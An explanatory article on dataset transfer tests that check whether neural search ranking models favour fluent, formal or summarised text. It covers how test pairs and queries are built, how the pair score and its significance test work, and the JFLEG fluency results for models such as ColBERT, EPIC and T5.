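# Testing ranking models for fluency, formality and summary preferences with text borrowed from other tasks

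## Ranking models and the reason to test them with text from other tasks

A ranking model is the part of a search engine that puts documents in order. It takes a query q and a document d and returns a number, written R(q, d). The search engine computes this number for every candidate document and sorts them from highest to lowest. Ideally the order follows relevance, which is how well people judge a document to meet the need behind the query. A "document" can be any stretch of text, and much of the research uses passages of a few sentences.

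A dataset transfer test examines what else affects the model's score. The tester borrows pairs of texts from a task unrelated to search, such as a language learner's sentence and a fluent speaker's correction of it, and checks which one the model scores higher for the same query. If the model consistently scores the corrections higher, it has a preference for fluent text. In this field, "preference" means only a tendency to give the higher score, whatever the reason. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in a preprint, *ABNIRML*, and the revised article of 2022 covers more kinds of model.

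### The kinds of model

The oldest kind still in regular use counts words. BM25, the standard lexical model, adds up a contribution from every query word t:

R(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) ]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the document, |d| is its length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ sets how quickly further repetitions of t stop adding much to the score, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily length counts against a document. BM25 is still a routine baseline, for instance in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026).

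BM25 is useful as a control because its formula does not include word order or grammar. If it scores formal sentences above informal ones, the cause has to be word counts or length.

The other models start from a language model, such as BERT or T5, that has learned from large amounts of running text. Researchers then train it further to rank. A cross-encoder takes the query and document together and outputs one score. VBERT ("vanilla BERT") joins the two texts into a single sequence, runs BERT on it and turns the first output vector into a score. The T5 ranking model also takes both texts at once, and its score reflects how likely it is to generate the word "true" rather than "false".

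A dense retriever turns the query and the document into separate vectors and compares them. ANCE makes one vector per text, while ColBERT makes one for each word or word fragment. Since the document vectors do not depend on the query, a search engine can compute them in advance, which makes each query much faster. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, report a delay per query of a few milliseconds for a one-vector model and of seconds for a BERT cross-encoder. EPIC also encodes the two texts separately, but its vectors have one entry for each item in the vocabulary, representing how important that item is to the text.

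SBERT differs from the other models in that it was trained on sentence similarity, logical entailment and duplicate questions, and never on relevance. It therefore serves as a second control. If VBERT shows a preference that SBERT does not, the preference is more likely to come from the relevance training than from the underlying language model. This is not certain, because SBERT's language model is also smaller and multilingual.

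MacAvaney and colleagues report how well each model does at ordinary ranking on TREC Deep Learning 2019, a benchmark of 43 questions with about 215 judged passages each. They use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Kind | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | lexical | 0.627 |
| SBERT | separate vectors, no relevance training | 0.465 |
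| VBERT | cross-encoder | 0.809 |
| T5, base size | cross-encoder | 0.868 |
| T5, large size | cross-encoder | 0.857 |
| EPIC | separate vocabulary-sized vectors | 0.809 |
| ANCE | dense retriever, one vector | 0.852 |
| ColBERT | dense retriever, many vectors | 0.873 |

These models date from 2019 to 2021. They are small by later standards, as *Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) notes of this whole line of research. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), search systems now commonly fetch a first batch of candidates with a lexical model or a dense retriever, then reorder it with a large language model that developers either fine-tune for the task or simply prompt.

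### How a model can learn something other than relevance

Most of the neural models in the table learned to rank from MS MARCO, a dataset built for research on reading comprehension. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, sampled questions from Bing search logs, collected about ten web passages for each, and asked human editors to write an answer from them and mark the passages they used. These marks were later reused as relevance labels, but Bajaj and colleagues warn that they are incomplete, since a passage may answer the question and still be unmarked. The training part holds about 809,000 questions and 8.8 million passages, and a question almost always has fewer than three marked passages.

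Each training step takes a question, a marked passage and an unmarked one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the marked passage scores higher. Training repeats this step very many times and uses no other information about relevance. As a result, according to Yu, Han and Park (2026) in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, one common training objective rewards "any feature that separates positives from negatives".

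If, of the ten passages they saw, the editors tended to use the ones that read well, marked passages would be more fluent on average than unmarked ones. A model could then reduce its training error by scoring fluent text higher, even when the text does not answer the question.

Fluency would then be a proxy for relevance, a property that accompanies relevance in the training data but is distinct from it. A traveller in a strange town uses a proxy when he picks the fullest restaurant because full restaurants usually serve good food. This method fails next to a railway station, where every restaurant is full whatever its food is like.

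Researchers have identified at least one proxy in MS MARCO, the position of the answer within the passage. Hofstätter and colleagues found that answers in the marked passages cluster near the start. They suspect that editors choosing among ten passages favoured those where the answer came early (in an earlier study, annotators who saw one passage at a time picked answers from throughout it). To test whether ranking models had learned the pattern, they cut every passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, which spreads the answers out evenly. A BERT cross-encoder trained on the original passages reached an MRR of 0.372 on the original test set and 0.336 on the rearranged one. A second copy, trained on rearranged passages, reached 0.357 and 0.355 on the same two sets.

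Damage to the text from the swap can't account for much of the drop in scores on MS MARCO. Hofstätter and colleagues made the same swap on SQuAD, a question set whose answers are already spread fairly evenly, and the cross-encoder's score only fell from 0.892 to 0.884.

Yu and colleagues deliberately built the proxy into the training data. They fine-tuned eight pretrained language models as dense retrievers, each several times, on about 41,000 synthetic questions whose answers were always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end of the document. All eight came to favour the position where the answers had been in training. The experiment concerns position, and style may behave differently, but it shows that a skew in the training data is enough to produce a preference.

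Not every model favors answers that appear early in a text. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), BM25 and three recent cross-encoders did about equally well wherever the answer appeared, while most of the dense retrievers got worse as it appeared later.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not reveal it

Someone who had only the original MS MARCO test set would have chosen the first cross-encoder, which relies on position, because it scored 0.372 and the second scored 0.357. The test questions came from the same editing process as the training questions, so early answers were common there too, and relying on position raised a model's score. A larger test set of the same kind would have the same flaw. A test can reveal that a model relies on a proxy only through cases where the proxy and relevance favor different passages, and a benchmark with the same skew as the training data has too few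 of these to noticeably change the average score.

A ranking model can score well on a benchmark and still fail badly on other text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested a dense retriever called Dragon+, whose recall within the top ten results is 0.74 on a standard set of search questions. The paper also built pairs of documents from a dataset for relation extraction, the task of pulling facts such as "who published what" out of text. In each pair, one document had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences, while the other repeated the name in the query but had no answer. For a question about the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, the decoy was the game's title twice over, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. Even the best models tested chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. The decoys deliberately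 combine several known weaknesses, so this result doesn't estimate everyday performance, but it couldn't have been predicted from the recall of 0.74.

### From axioms to borrowed text

Researchers could find such faults in older ranking models by analysing their formulas. Since the 1990s they have written down retrieval axioms, rules that any sensible ranking model should obey; the best-known set is that of Fang, Tao and Zhai from 2004. Under one axiom, TFC1, if two documents are equally long and the query is a single word, the document that contains the word more often should score higher. Under another, LNC2, pasting a document onto the end of itself should not lower its score. Researchers can check BM25 against these rules with some algebra, and they have repaired several older formulas that broke one. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey by Saha, Majumdar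 and Mitra (2022), counts BM25 among the models generally regarded as inherently explainable. Algebra can't be used this way on a neural model, whose scores depend on millions of learned weights.

Rennings, Moraes and Hauff (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models*, used data instead of algebra to test whether models satisfy axioms. Each of their diagnostic datasets is a collection of queries and documents for which an axiom determines the correct order, and a model's score is the fraction it orders that way. They had to loosen the axioms first because no example in their collection of Wikipedia passages met the original conditions exactly. They compared six models on four axioms. A neural model called aNMM ranked documents best, but query likelihood, an old lexical model, scored higher than aNMM on all four axioms. Across the six models, the correlation between axiom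 scores and ranking quality was 0.44, which is not significant with so few models.

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2020) extended the approach to nine axioms and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they had trained on web search data. DistilBERT ranked about 40% better than query likelihood, but on most of the axioms it agreed with the prescribed order about half the time, as often as chance. On documents pasted together with copies of themselves, it almost never agreed.

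Câmara and Hauff also checked the axioms against human relevance labels, and several did badly. In the cases they could check, the order that TFC1 prescribes matched the labels 91% of the time, but the rule that query words should stand close together matched only 18% of the time. There is little reason to expect a model trained on such labels to follow such a rule, so breaking it is not necessarily a failing in the model.

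Later work showed that neural models do register word counts. van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, traced the signal for repeated query words to three small components inside TAS-B, a dense retriever. They used the 100 queries on which the chosen word changed the score most, so their result shows that the mechanism exists but is weaker evidence of how much it affects ordinary rankings. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) described axioms made to fit neural models as still missing.

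MacAvaney and colleagues dropped the assumption that one text in each pair should rank higher. In their tests, they record which text a model scores higher, without judging whether it should. The difficulty then is finding the pairs, and they offer three strategies for doing so.

In the first type, measure and match, the tester searches an existing collection for two documents that agree on one measurable property and differ on another. For example, they may contain the query words equally often but differ in relevance. On that test, which is scored from −1 to +1, BM25 gets −0.03 and the large T5 gets +0.53, so T5 clearly picks up something about relevance that word counts miss. Most of the earlier diagnostic datasets are of this type, which only works for properties that a program can measure.

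Textual manipulation avoids the search for matching documents by creating the second text from the first. A program shuffles the words, removes the punctuation or inserts common misspellings. This works with any document, but the altered text may be unlike anything a search engine would process in practice.

Fluency is hard to test by either matching or manipulating documents. Matching requires a reliable automatic measure of how much a text reads as if a native speaker had written it, and pairs of documents that have the same content but differ on that measure. Such pairs are rare in search collections. Manipulation requires a program that consistently makes prose more or less fluent without changing its meaning, which MacAvaney and colleagues judged difficult with the techniques of 2020.

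Language models have since become good at rewriting, so the second obstacle is now smaller. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cites evidence from Dai and colleagues that neural ranking models favour text for being machine-written. A machine rewrite would therefore change both the property being tested and the source of the text, and the tester could not tell which change affected the score.

Dataset transfer, the third strategy, uses pairs of texts that people have already written. Grammar correction researchers had paid for fluent versions of clumsy sentences, style researchers had collected formal rewrites of casual ones, and news publishers had been summarising their own articles for years. Researchers have continued to borrow data to test newer models. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* took its questions from SQuAD, and *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026)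 tests large language models on clusters of related news stories from the Multi-News collection. Borrowed sentence pairs usually come without the search query that R(q, d) requires.

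## Building the test pairs and scoring them

A tester builds and runs a dataset transfer test in seven steps:

1. Choose a dataset of text pairs in which one side consistently has more of some property, such as fluency.
2. Call the text with more of the property d₁ and the other text d₂.
3. Find a query q that suits both texts.
4. Discard the pairs for which there is no suitable query.
5. Run the ranking model on both texts with the same query, which gives R(q, d₁) and R(q, d₂).
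6. Convert the difference between the two scores into +1, 0 or −1, treating very small differences as 0.
7. Average these numbers over all the pairs.

The last three steps take a few lines of code, but the first four require more judgement, and a mistake in them can produce a preference unrelated to the property being tested.

### Choosing the pairs and their direction

The tester must know which text in every pair has more of the property. Corrections of learners' sentences meet this condition because the correction is meant to be more fluent. Paraphrases do not, since either text could be d₁. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore ruled out paraphrases in their 2020 preprint. The 2022 article includes them through a symmetric version of the test, which only counts how often the two scores differ by more than the threshold, regardless of which is higher.

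The texts in a pair can differ consistently in something other than the property being tested. In the fluency dataset, d₁ is always an edited text and d₂ always an original, so a model that ranked edited text higher for some other reason would appear to favour fluency. In the formality dataset, annotators rewrote informal sentences formally and formal sentences informally, so a tester can compute the score separately for each group. If the model ranks formal text higher in both groups, editing alone can't be the cause.

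Readers of published scores should also check which text is d₁. In MacAvaney and colleagues' general description of the method, d₂ has the attribute, and in their illustration d₂ is the summary. In the tests they ran, however, d₁ is the fluent, formal or summarised text, so a positive score means a preference for that text.

### Finding a query

For sentence pairs without context, MacAvaney and colleagues use a random noun phrase that appears in both sentences as the query. Suppose a learner wrote "Many people is suffering for the noisy of traffics" and a fluent speaker corrected this to "Many people suffer from traffic noise". The only noun phrase they share is "many people", so this becomes the query. Both sentences contain it, so neither loses points for lacking the query words.

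However, hardly anyone would type "many people" into a search engine, and neither sentence answers it well. The questions in MS MARCO average 7.5 words, so a model trained on them may respond to style differently when the query is a two-word fragment. In the preprint, MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledge that such a test pairs authentic texts with an artificial query.

Using random noun phrases also favours lightly edited pairs, because a pair drops out if its two sentences share no noun phrase. This pair would have dropped out if the learner had misspelt "people". The worst-written sentences are therefore the most likely to be missing from the test.

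If the texts come from a question-and-answer site, the tester can use the original questions. The formality sentences come from Yahoo Answers, and MacAvaney and colleagues traced them back to the questions posted there. These are real requests for information, but a single sentence from a longer answer may not answer the question by itself. The wording of the question can also favour one version. A question written in slang is likely to share more words with the informal version of an answer, so a model that rewards shared words would score that version higher even if formality itself had no effect.

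For news summaries, the query is the article's title. Researchers had already used titles as stand-in queries to train ranking models. A title and a summary both give the article's main point briefly, so they tend to use the same words, while the article mixes those words with hundreds of others. A model can therefore score the summary higher because it shares more words with the title, rather than because it is shorter. Titles also differ from most queries because their writers already know what the article contains.

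Fayyaz and colleagues built their pairs from a relation-extraction dataset and generated queries from templates. Each type of fact has its own template, so the relation "educated at" becomes "Where was … educated?" with the person's name filled in. Such a query resembles a real question, and the tester knows which sentence contains the answer, so the tester can keep the answer in both texts or deliberately remove it from one. Templates only work if someone has already labelled the facts in the texts, and every question about a given relation has the same wording.

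Running BM25 on the finished pairs as a control is an easy way to find problems, whichever method the tester uses. One of the tests in the 2022 article pairs biased Wikipedia sentences with editors' neutral rewrites. BM25 scored +0.31 in favour of the rewrites, while none of the neural models trained on relevance exceeded +0.13. MacAvaney and colleagues think BM25 was probably responding to length, since the rewrites tend to be shorter. This difference could also have affected the other models, so their scores on these pairs don't isolate a preference for neutral text.

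### Discarding unusable pairs

With noun-phrase queries, MacAvaney and colleagues discard a pair if the two texts have no noun phrase in common. With questions and titles, they discard it if either text shares no words with the query. They compare words in their dictionary form, so that "suffers" matches "suffer", and ignore very common words such as "the". The overlap does not have to be equal, so one text may contain three of the query words and the other only one.

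Every such rule changes which texts remain in the test, so it helps to know how many pairs the tester discarded and why. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this. It tests whether retrieval models distinguish a document that supports a claim from a nearly identical one that supports the opposite. A language model rewrote the relevant sentence in each document. For example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into one that the count often remains elevated.

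Of the 116,842 combinations of a claim and a supporting document, 63,372 (54%) became test pairs. Most of the others were lost because the language model could not find the passage supporting the claim (36% of the total). Edits that came out empty or failed the checks accounted for only 4%.

A second language model then reviewed the surviving pairs and confirmed that 78% met all three criteria: the edited document no longer supports the original claim, it does support the new one, and the rest of the text is intact. Two people also checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim in 88% of them, the other in 58%. Neither Abrishamchian and colleagues nor MacAvaney and colleagues examined whether the documents they discarded differ systematically from the ones they kept. A tester could partly check this by comparing the length and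 the number of edits in the two groups.

### Human-written pairs and machine rewrites

A borrowed dataset has a fixed number of pairs and covers only the properties its creators cared about, but a language model can cheaply produce pairs for almost any property. For *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites.

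Language models change more of a text than the tester asks them to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and three language models revised the same kind of essay. People rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the language models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, which made the writing more formal and less personal. A tester who asks for a more fluent version is therefore likely to get one that is also more formal.

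*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 use a narrower vocabulary and fewer kinds of sentence construction than human news writers or older language models. Their sentences are also easier to parse, which suggests that the text is more predictable. If a ranking model favours predictable text, a test built from language-model rewrites would seem to show a preference for whatever property the tester asked the language model to add.

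Reber and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be and propose a correction. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers, but the problem is the same for ranking models. In one experiment, they measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably does not. They added typing errors to the reviews that start with a vowel and then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its first letter. One review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6, and its rewrite, beginning "Great", scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests a penalty of 2.0 for starting with a vowel, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors without being asked.

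They correct this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review again began with "It", but without the errors, and it also received −5.6. The difference is now zero, as it should be. In a ranking test, the tester would likewise compare R(q, first rewrite) with R(q, second rewrite) and leave out the original.

This works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and simply add to or subtract from the score. That is plausible for a property like sentiment, since there is no obvious reason for GPT-4o to fix more errors in positive reviews than in negative ones. It is much less plausible for fluency, where correcting errors is the intended change in one direction. In the other direction, the language model has to generate errors, and these may look nothing like a real learner's.

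Abrishamchian and colleagues limited the damage differently, by letting the language model rewrite only the passage that supports the claim. Their method suits a property found in one sentence, but fluency and formality are spread over the whole text, so human-written pairs are still safer for testing them. Machine rewrites make most sense for properties that nobody has collected pairs for.

### From two scores to one number

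Once the pairs and queries are ready, the model scores both texts in each pair. MacAvaney and colleagues convert the two scores into an effect:

eff(q, d₁, d₂) = +1 if R(q, d₁) − R(q, d₂) > δ

eff(q, d₁, d₂) = −1 if R(q, d₁) − R(q, d₂) < −δ

eff(q, d₁, d₂) = 0 otherwise

The pair score s is the average effect over the set S of test pairs, where |S| is the number of pairs:

s = (1 / |S|) · Σ eff(q, d₁, d₂)

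The value of s runs from −1, if the model scores d₂ clearly higher in every pair, to +1, if it always scores d₁ clearly higher. In the symmetric version for paraphrases, the effect is 1 if the scores differ by more than δ in either direction and 0 otherwise, so s runs from 0 to 1.

The threshold δ is needed because neural models almost never give two different texts the same score. Without it, a difference in the sixth decimal place would count as much as one that moves a document from tenth place to first. The same δ can't be used for every model because models score on different scales. BM25 scores can reach 20 or more on a long query, while a dense retriever that uses cosine similarity never scores above 1.

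MacAvaney and colleagues therefore derive δ from each model's own rankings. The model ranks the candidate passages for a set of ordinary search questions. For each question, they take the ten highest scores and compute the nine gaps between neighbours. The median of these gaps is δ. Suppose a model gives its ten best passages for one question these scores:

8.0, 7.2, 6.9, 6.8, 6.3, 6.1, 5.7, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9

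The gaps are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and their median is 0.3. (In the real procedure, the median covers the gaps from all the questions together. With the 43 questions of TREC Deep Learning 2019, that makes 387 gaps.)

Since half of the gaps are no larger than the median, a passage that gains more than δ would overtake the one directly above it at least half the time, so a difference of this size is likely to change what a user sees. Setting a separate δ for each query would require a full collection of documents to rank, which a borrowed set of sentence pairs doesn't include.

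One weakness of this choice is that δ comes from real questions and full passages, while many of the test pairs are single sentences with a noun phrase as the query. If a model's scores are more spread out on these pairs, δ will be too small, and trivial differences will count as preferences. If the scores are less spread out, the test will miss real preferences. A tester can get some idea of how much this affects the results by varying δ, as MacAvaney and colleagues did.

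### A worked example

The five pairs below are invented. Each contains a corrected sentence (d₁) and a learner's original (d₂). The model's threshold is 0.30, as computed above.

| Query | R(q, d₁) | R(q, d₂) | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| many people | 4.10 | 3.20 | +0.90 | +1 |
| public transport | 6.35 | 6.25 | +0.10 | 0 |
| the museum | 5.00 | 5.45 | −0.45 | −1 |
| a foreign language | 7.20 | 6.80 | +0.40 | +1 |
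| my grandmother | 4.15 | 3.90 | +0.25 | 0 |

The effects add up to +1, and dividing by five gives a pair score of +0.20. The model scored the corrected sentence higher in four of the five pairs, but in two of those the difference was too small to count. With δ set to zero, the pair score would be +0.60.

### How the 2020 and 2022 versions differ

The 2020 preprint and the 2022 article use the same effect function and the same average, but their scores are not interchangeable. The comparison also includes LightGBM, which uses decision trees to combine features such as word overlap, and DocT5Query, which adds likely queries to each document before BM25 scores it. KNRM, C-KNRM and WMD (Word Mover's Distance), also in the comparison, compare texts using a fixed vector for each word.

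| | 2020 preprint | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Models in both | BM25, LightGBM, DocT5Query, VBERT, EPIC, T5 | the same, with T5 in two sizes |
| Models in one version only | KNRM, C-KNRM | WMD, SBERT, ColBERT, ANCE |
| Rankings used to set δ | MS MARCO development questions, with the top 100 passages from BM25 | TREC Deep Learning 2019, with its official candidate passages |
| Significance level | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |
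| Paraphrase test | excluded | included, in symmetric form |

The 2022 article also describes scoring long news articles with VBERT and EPIC by processing them as several passages and combining the results, a step the preprint does not mention. Between the two versions, EPIC's preference on two of the three news summary datasets changed from positive to negative, so anyone quoting a score should give the year. The online entry for the preprint now displays the revised text by default, so a reader who follows a reference to the 2020 version may find different numbers from the ones cited.

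### What the pair score leaves out

A pair score near 0 can come from two very different behaviours. In one test from the preprint, MacAvaney and colleagues replaced each document with the text of the query. Some users would want such a result, such as those looking for a page by its title, but someone with a question learns nothing from seeing it repeated.

On 2,501 relevant documents, EPIC scored the bare query clearly higher 1,321 times and the real document clearly higher 1,129 times. The other 51 pairs fell within the threshold. EPIC therefore had a clear preference in 98% of the pairs, but the two directions almost cancelled out. The pair score is (1,321 − 1,129) / 2,501, or +0.08, which is close to the zero that a model with no preference would get.

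LightGBM is an example of actual indifference. It scored 0.00 on the symmetric paraphrase test, where effects can't cancel out because they are never negative, so practically none of the 3,421 pairs differed by more than δ.

Publishing the number of positive, neutral and negative effects alongside the pair score would remove the ambiguity and also make higher scores more informative. On the fluency pairs in the preprint, EPIC scored +0.19, and 3,124 of the 5,069 effects were neutral, meaning that the correction made too little difference to count. These figures imply that EPIC preferred the corrected sentence in roughly 1,450 pairs, about three quarters of the non-neutral ones, and the original in roughly 490.

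A pair score near the maximum shows that a preference is consistent, but the preference may still be small. A model that adds a bonus slightly larger than δ to every fluent text gets the maximum score of +1, although the bonus will often move a document up by only one place. A model that adds ten times δ to six fluent texts out of ten and nothing to the rest scores only +0.60, yet it could do much more damage to a ranking.

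Abrishamchian and colleagues avoid this by reporting both the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the original document higher and the median size of the gap. For documents where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, with a median gap of 0.13. Qwen3, a dense retriever built on a large language model, did so in 58%, with a median gap of 0.01. The researchers warn that the gaps are comparable only within one model, because models score on different scales. Dividing each gap by the model's δ would give a common unit.

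They do not use a threshold, so 84% against 16% corresponds to a pair score of +0.68 with δ at zero. BM25 can only have responded to word counts or length, although they describe it as better at distinguishing the original from its negated version. An edit that drops a query word or makes the document one word longer lowers its BM25 score slightly, and without a threshold any drop counts in full. They also compared the three retrievers on different subsets of the pairs (28,952 for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3), because a pair counted only if the model had retrieved both documents among its top 1,000.

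Models also react to almost any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this in *Compared to What?* with language models that answer medical questions. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same proportion of the text.

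Ranking models are at least as sensitive to wording. In the 2022 article's paraphrase test, the scores for two sentences with the same meaning differed by more than δ in 82% of pairs for VBERT and 94% for SBERT. A random change of wording would therefore probably produce a +1 or a −1, so a single +1 is very weak evidence that the model responded to fluency or formality.

Averaging partly protects against this. Yang and colleagues' 14.9% counts every changed answer, whatever its direction, so random reactions add to it. In a directional pair score, random reactions should be positive about as often as negative and cancel out over thousands of pairs. Averaging does not help when an incidental change tends to go the same way, as in the Wikipedia pairs, where the neutral version is usually shorter. A matched paraphrase will reveal this problem only if it also matches the change in length.

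Yang and colleagues also point out that cutting continuous scores into categories loses information. If a model lowers its probability for "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the change goes unrecorded. The effect function loses information in the same way, because differences of 0.29 and 0.01 both become 0 if δ is 0.30. In their experiments, measures that use the full probabilities detected effects far more reliably than measures based on the final answer.

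### The significance test

MacAvaney and colleagues mark each score as statistically significant or not, but the test behind the mark does not use the pair score. It is a paired t-test on the raw scores, with no threshold:

t = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of pairs. In the worked example, the average difference is 0.24 and the denominator is 0.22, so t is about 1.1. With only five pairs, t would have to reach 2.78 to meet even the lenient standard of p < 0.05.

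The t-test and the pair score can disagree because only the t-test takes the size of each difference into account. If the difference for "the museum" had been −1.65 instead of −0.45, the effect would still be −1 and the pair score still +0.20, but the average difference and t would both be zero.

Something similar may have happened with WMD. It scored +0.91 on summaries from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, so it must have clearly preferred the summary in at least 91% of the 17,938 pairs. MacAvaney and colleagues nevertheless mark the result as not significant. They do not explain why, but a few very large differences in favour of the full article would be enough to make it so.

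A result can also be significant when the pair score is close to zero. On the 178,252 Wikipedia neutrality pairs, the smaller T5 model has a pair score of −0.00, yet the result is marked significant. With so many pairs, the t-test can detect an average difference far too small to affect any ranking. The significance mark therefore shows that the average raw difference is unlikely to be exactly zero, but readers still need the pair score to judge whether the difference matters.

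Both versions apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests in a table. The 2022 dataset transfer results cover 16 sets of pairs and 11 models. If each combination counts as one test, there are 176 tests, and a result needs p < 0.00006 to be significant. The corresponding 2020 table has 64 combinations, so a result there needs p < 0.00002. The 2020 threshold was therefore about 3.6 times stricter, although the nominal levels differ by a factor of 10.

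Fayyaz and colleagues use the t-statistic as their measure of preference. It requires no threshold and does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But it does depend on the number of pairs, so an equally strong preference would produce a t twice as large with four times as many pairs. Their comparisons are fair because each of their tests has 250 queries, but their t-statistics can't be compared directly with one from a test with 5,000 pairs. Dividing t by √n, where n is the number of pairs, corrects for this.

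A t-test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in several of these datasets they are not. Four people corrected each sentence in the fluency dataset, so its 5,073 pairs could come from fewer than 1,300 learners' sentences. If the model gives one of those sentences an unusually low score, all four corrections will look better by comparison, and the t-test will treat them as four independent observations. The pair score is therefore less certain than it would be with the same number of independent pairs, though it is not biased.

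The t-test underestimates the standard error when differences that share a source sentence are positively correlated, and the size of the error depends on that correlation, ρ. With four corrections per sentence, the variance of the average is 1 + 3ρ times what the t-test assumes. If ρ is 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.6 times the calculated one, and if the four corrections are nearly identical, it is about twice as large. A strong result would still be significant, but one that barely passed might not be. The tester can avoid the problem by averaging the differences for each source sentence and running the t-test on those averages, with n as the number of sentences.

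## Testing for a preference for fluent text

The fluency test takes its pairs from JFLEG, a dataset for evaluating software that corrects grammar. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) built it from 1,511 sentences that learners of English had written for the TOEFL exam, and collected four corrections of each. They recruited 50 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had them pass a five-sentence trial before writing the corrections.

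The instructions were to write a sentence that sounded natural to a native speaker but kept as much of the original as possible. One learner wrote "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". Repairing only the errors gives "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but still odd. The fluent version is "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it".

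The query for this pair could be "people", which appears in both the learner's sentence and the fluent version. "Impression" would not work, because in the fluent version it is only part of the phrase "such a good impression".

Most corrections are small, changing on average 13 characters in a sentence of 94, though this is at least twice as much as in the four other correction datasets that Napoles and colleagues examined. The correctors left 14% of the sentences unchanged. MacAvaney and colleagues mention discarding pairs without a shared noun phrase, but not pairs of identical sentences. If they kept identical pairs, each counts as 0 and pulls the pair score towards zero. At most about a sixth of the test pairs could be identical, and removing that many would raise a score of +0.24 to about +0.29.

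### The scores

These are the pair scores from the 2022 article, for 5,073 pairs with the learners' own spelling and 5,187 pairs with corrected spelling. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Learners' spelling | Corrected spelling |
|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| EPIC | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| ANCE | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| T5, base size | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| VBERT | +0.10 | +0.07 |
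| T5, large size | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| BM25 | +0.03 | +0.01* |
| DocT5Query | +0.02* | −0.01* |
| SBERT | 0.00* | −0.03* |
| LightGBM | 0.00* | 0.00* |
| WMD | −0.07* | +0.05* |

All six neural models trained to rank on MS MARCO favour the fluent sentences. SBERT, the control without relevance training, does not, which suggests that the preference comes from that training. BM25's small preference can only come from sentence length or an extra occurrence of a query word.

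The second column is a control for spelling. The dataset's GitHub repository, *JFLEG (JHU FLuency-Extended GUG) corpus*, by keisks, includes a copy of the learners' sentences corrected by Enchant, an automatic spell checker. If the models' preference were only due to misspelt words, it should disappear on this copy, but it remains in all six. The scores of EPIC and the smaller T5 hardly change, while ANCE's falls by almost half, so spelling probably accounts for a good part of ANCE's preference.

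The control removes only misspellings that are not real words. One learner wrote "form Germany" for "from Germany" and "many conch wanna term work" where the corrector understood "many coaches wanted teamwork". A spell checker would normally leave "form", "conch" and "term" unchanged because they are real words.

Puzzlingly, the larger T5 model's preference nearly doubles once the spelling is correct. The control has 114 more pairs, presumably because correct spelling gives more pairs a noun phrase in common. But even if T5 had scored the fluent sentence higher in all 114, its preference score would only have risen to about +0.09. The T5 model in the preprint shows a similar rise, from +0.12 to +0.21, so this is unlikely to be a fluke. MacAvaney and colleagues don't explain the rise, but a spell checker sometimes replaces a recognisable misspelling with the wrong word, which changes the sentence's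 meaning, and this may affect T5's scores.

Scores of +0.07 to +0.24 look weak on a scale that runs to +1, but they include all the pairs in which the difference was below the threshold. If z is the share of these neutral pairs and s the pair score, then

share of non-neutral pairs that favour the fluent text = ½ · (1 + s / (1 − z))

For EPIC in the preprint, where 62% of the pairs were neutral, this gives the three quarters mentioned earlier.

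The corresponding counts for the other models are unpublished, so the range of possible percentages is wide. ColBERT's +0.24 would mean 62% if it had no neutral pairs and 81% if it had as many as EPIC. The second figure is probably too high, because changes of wording affect ColBERT more often than EPIC (in 85% of the paraphrase pairs, against 65%). For the larger T5, the same two assumptions give 54% and 59%, both of which indicate a slight preference.

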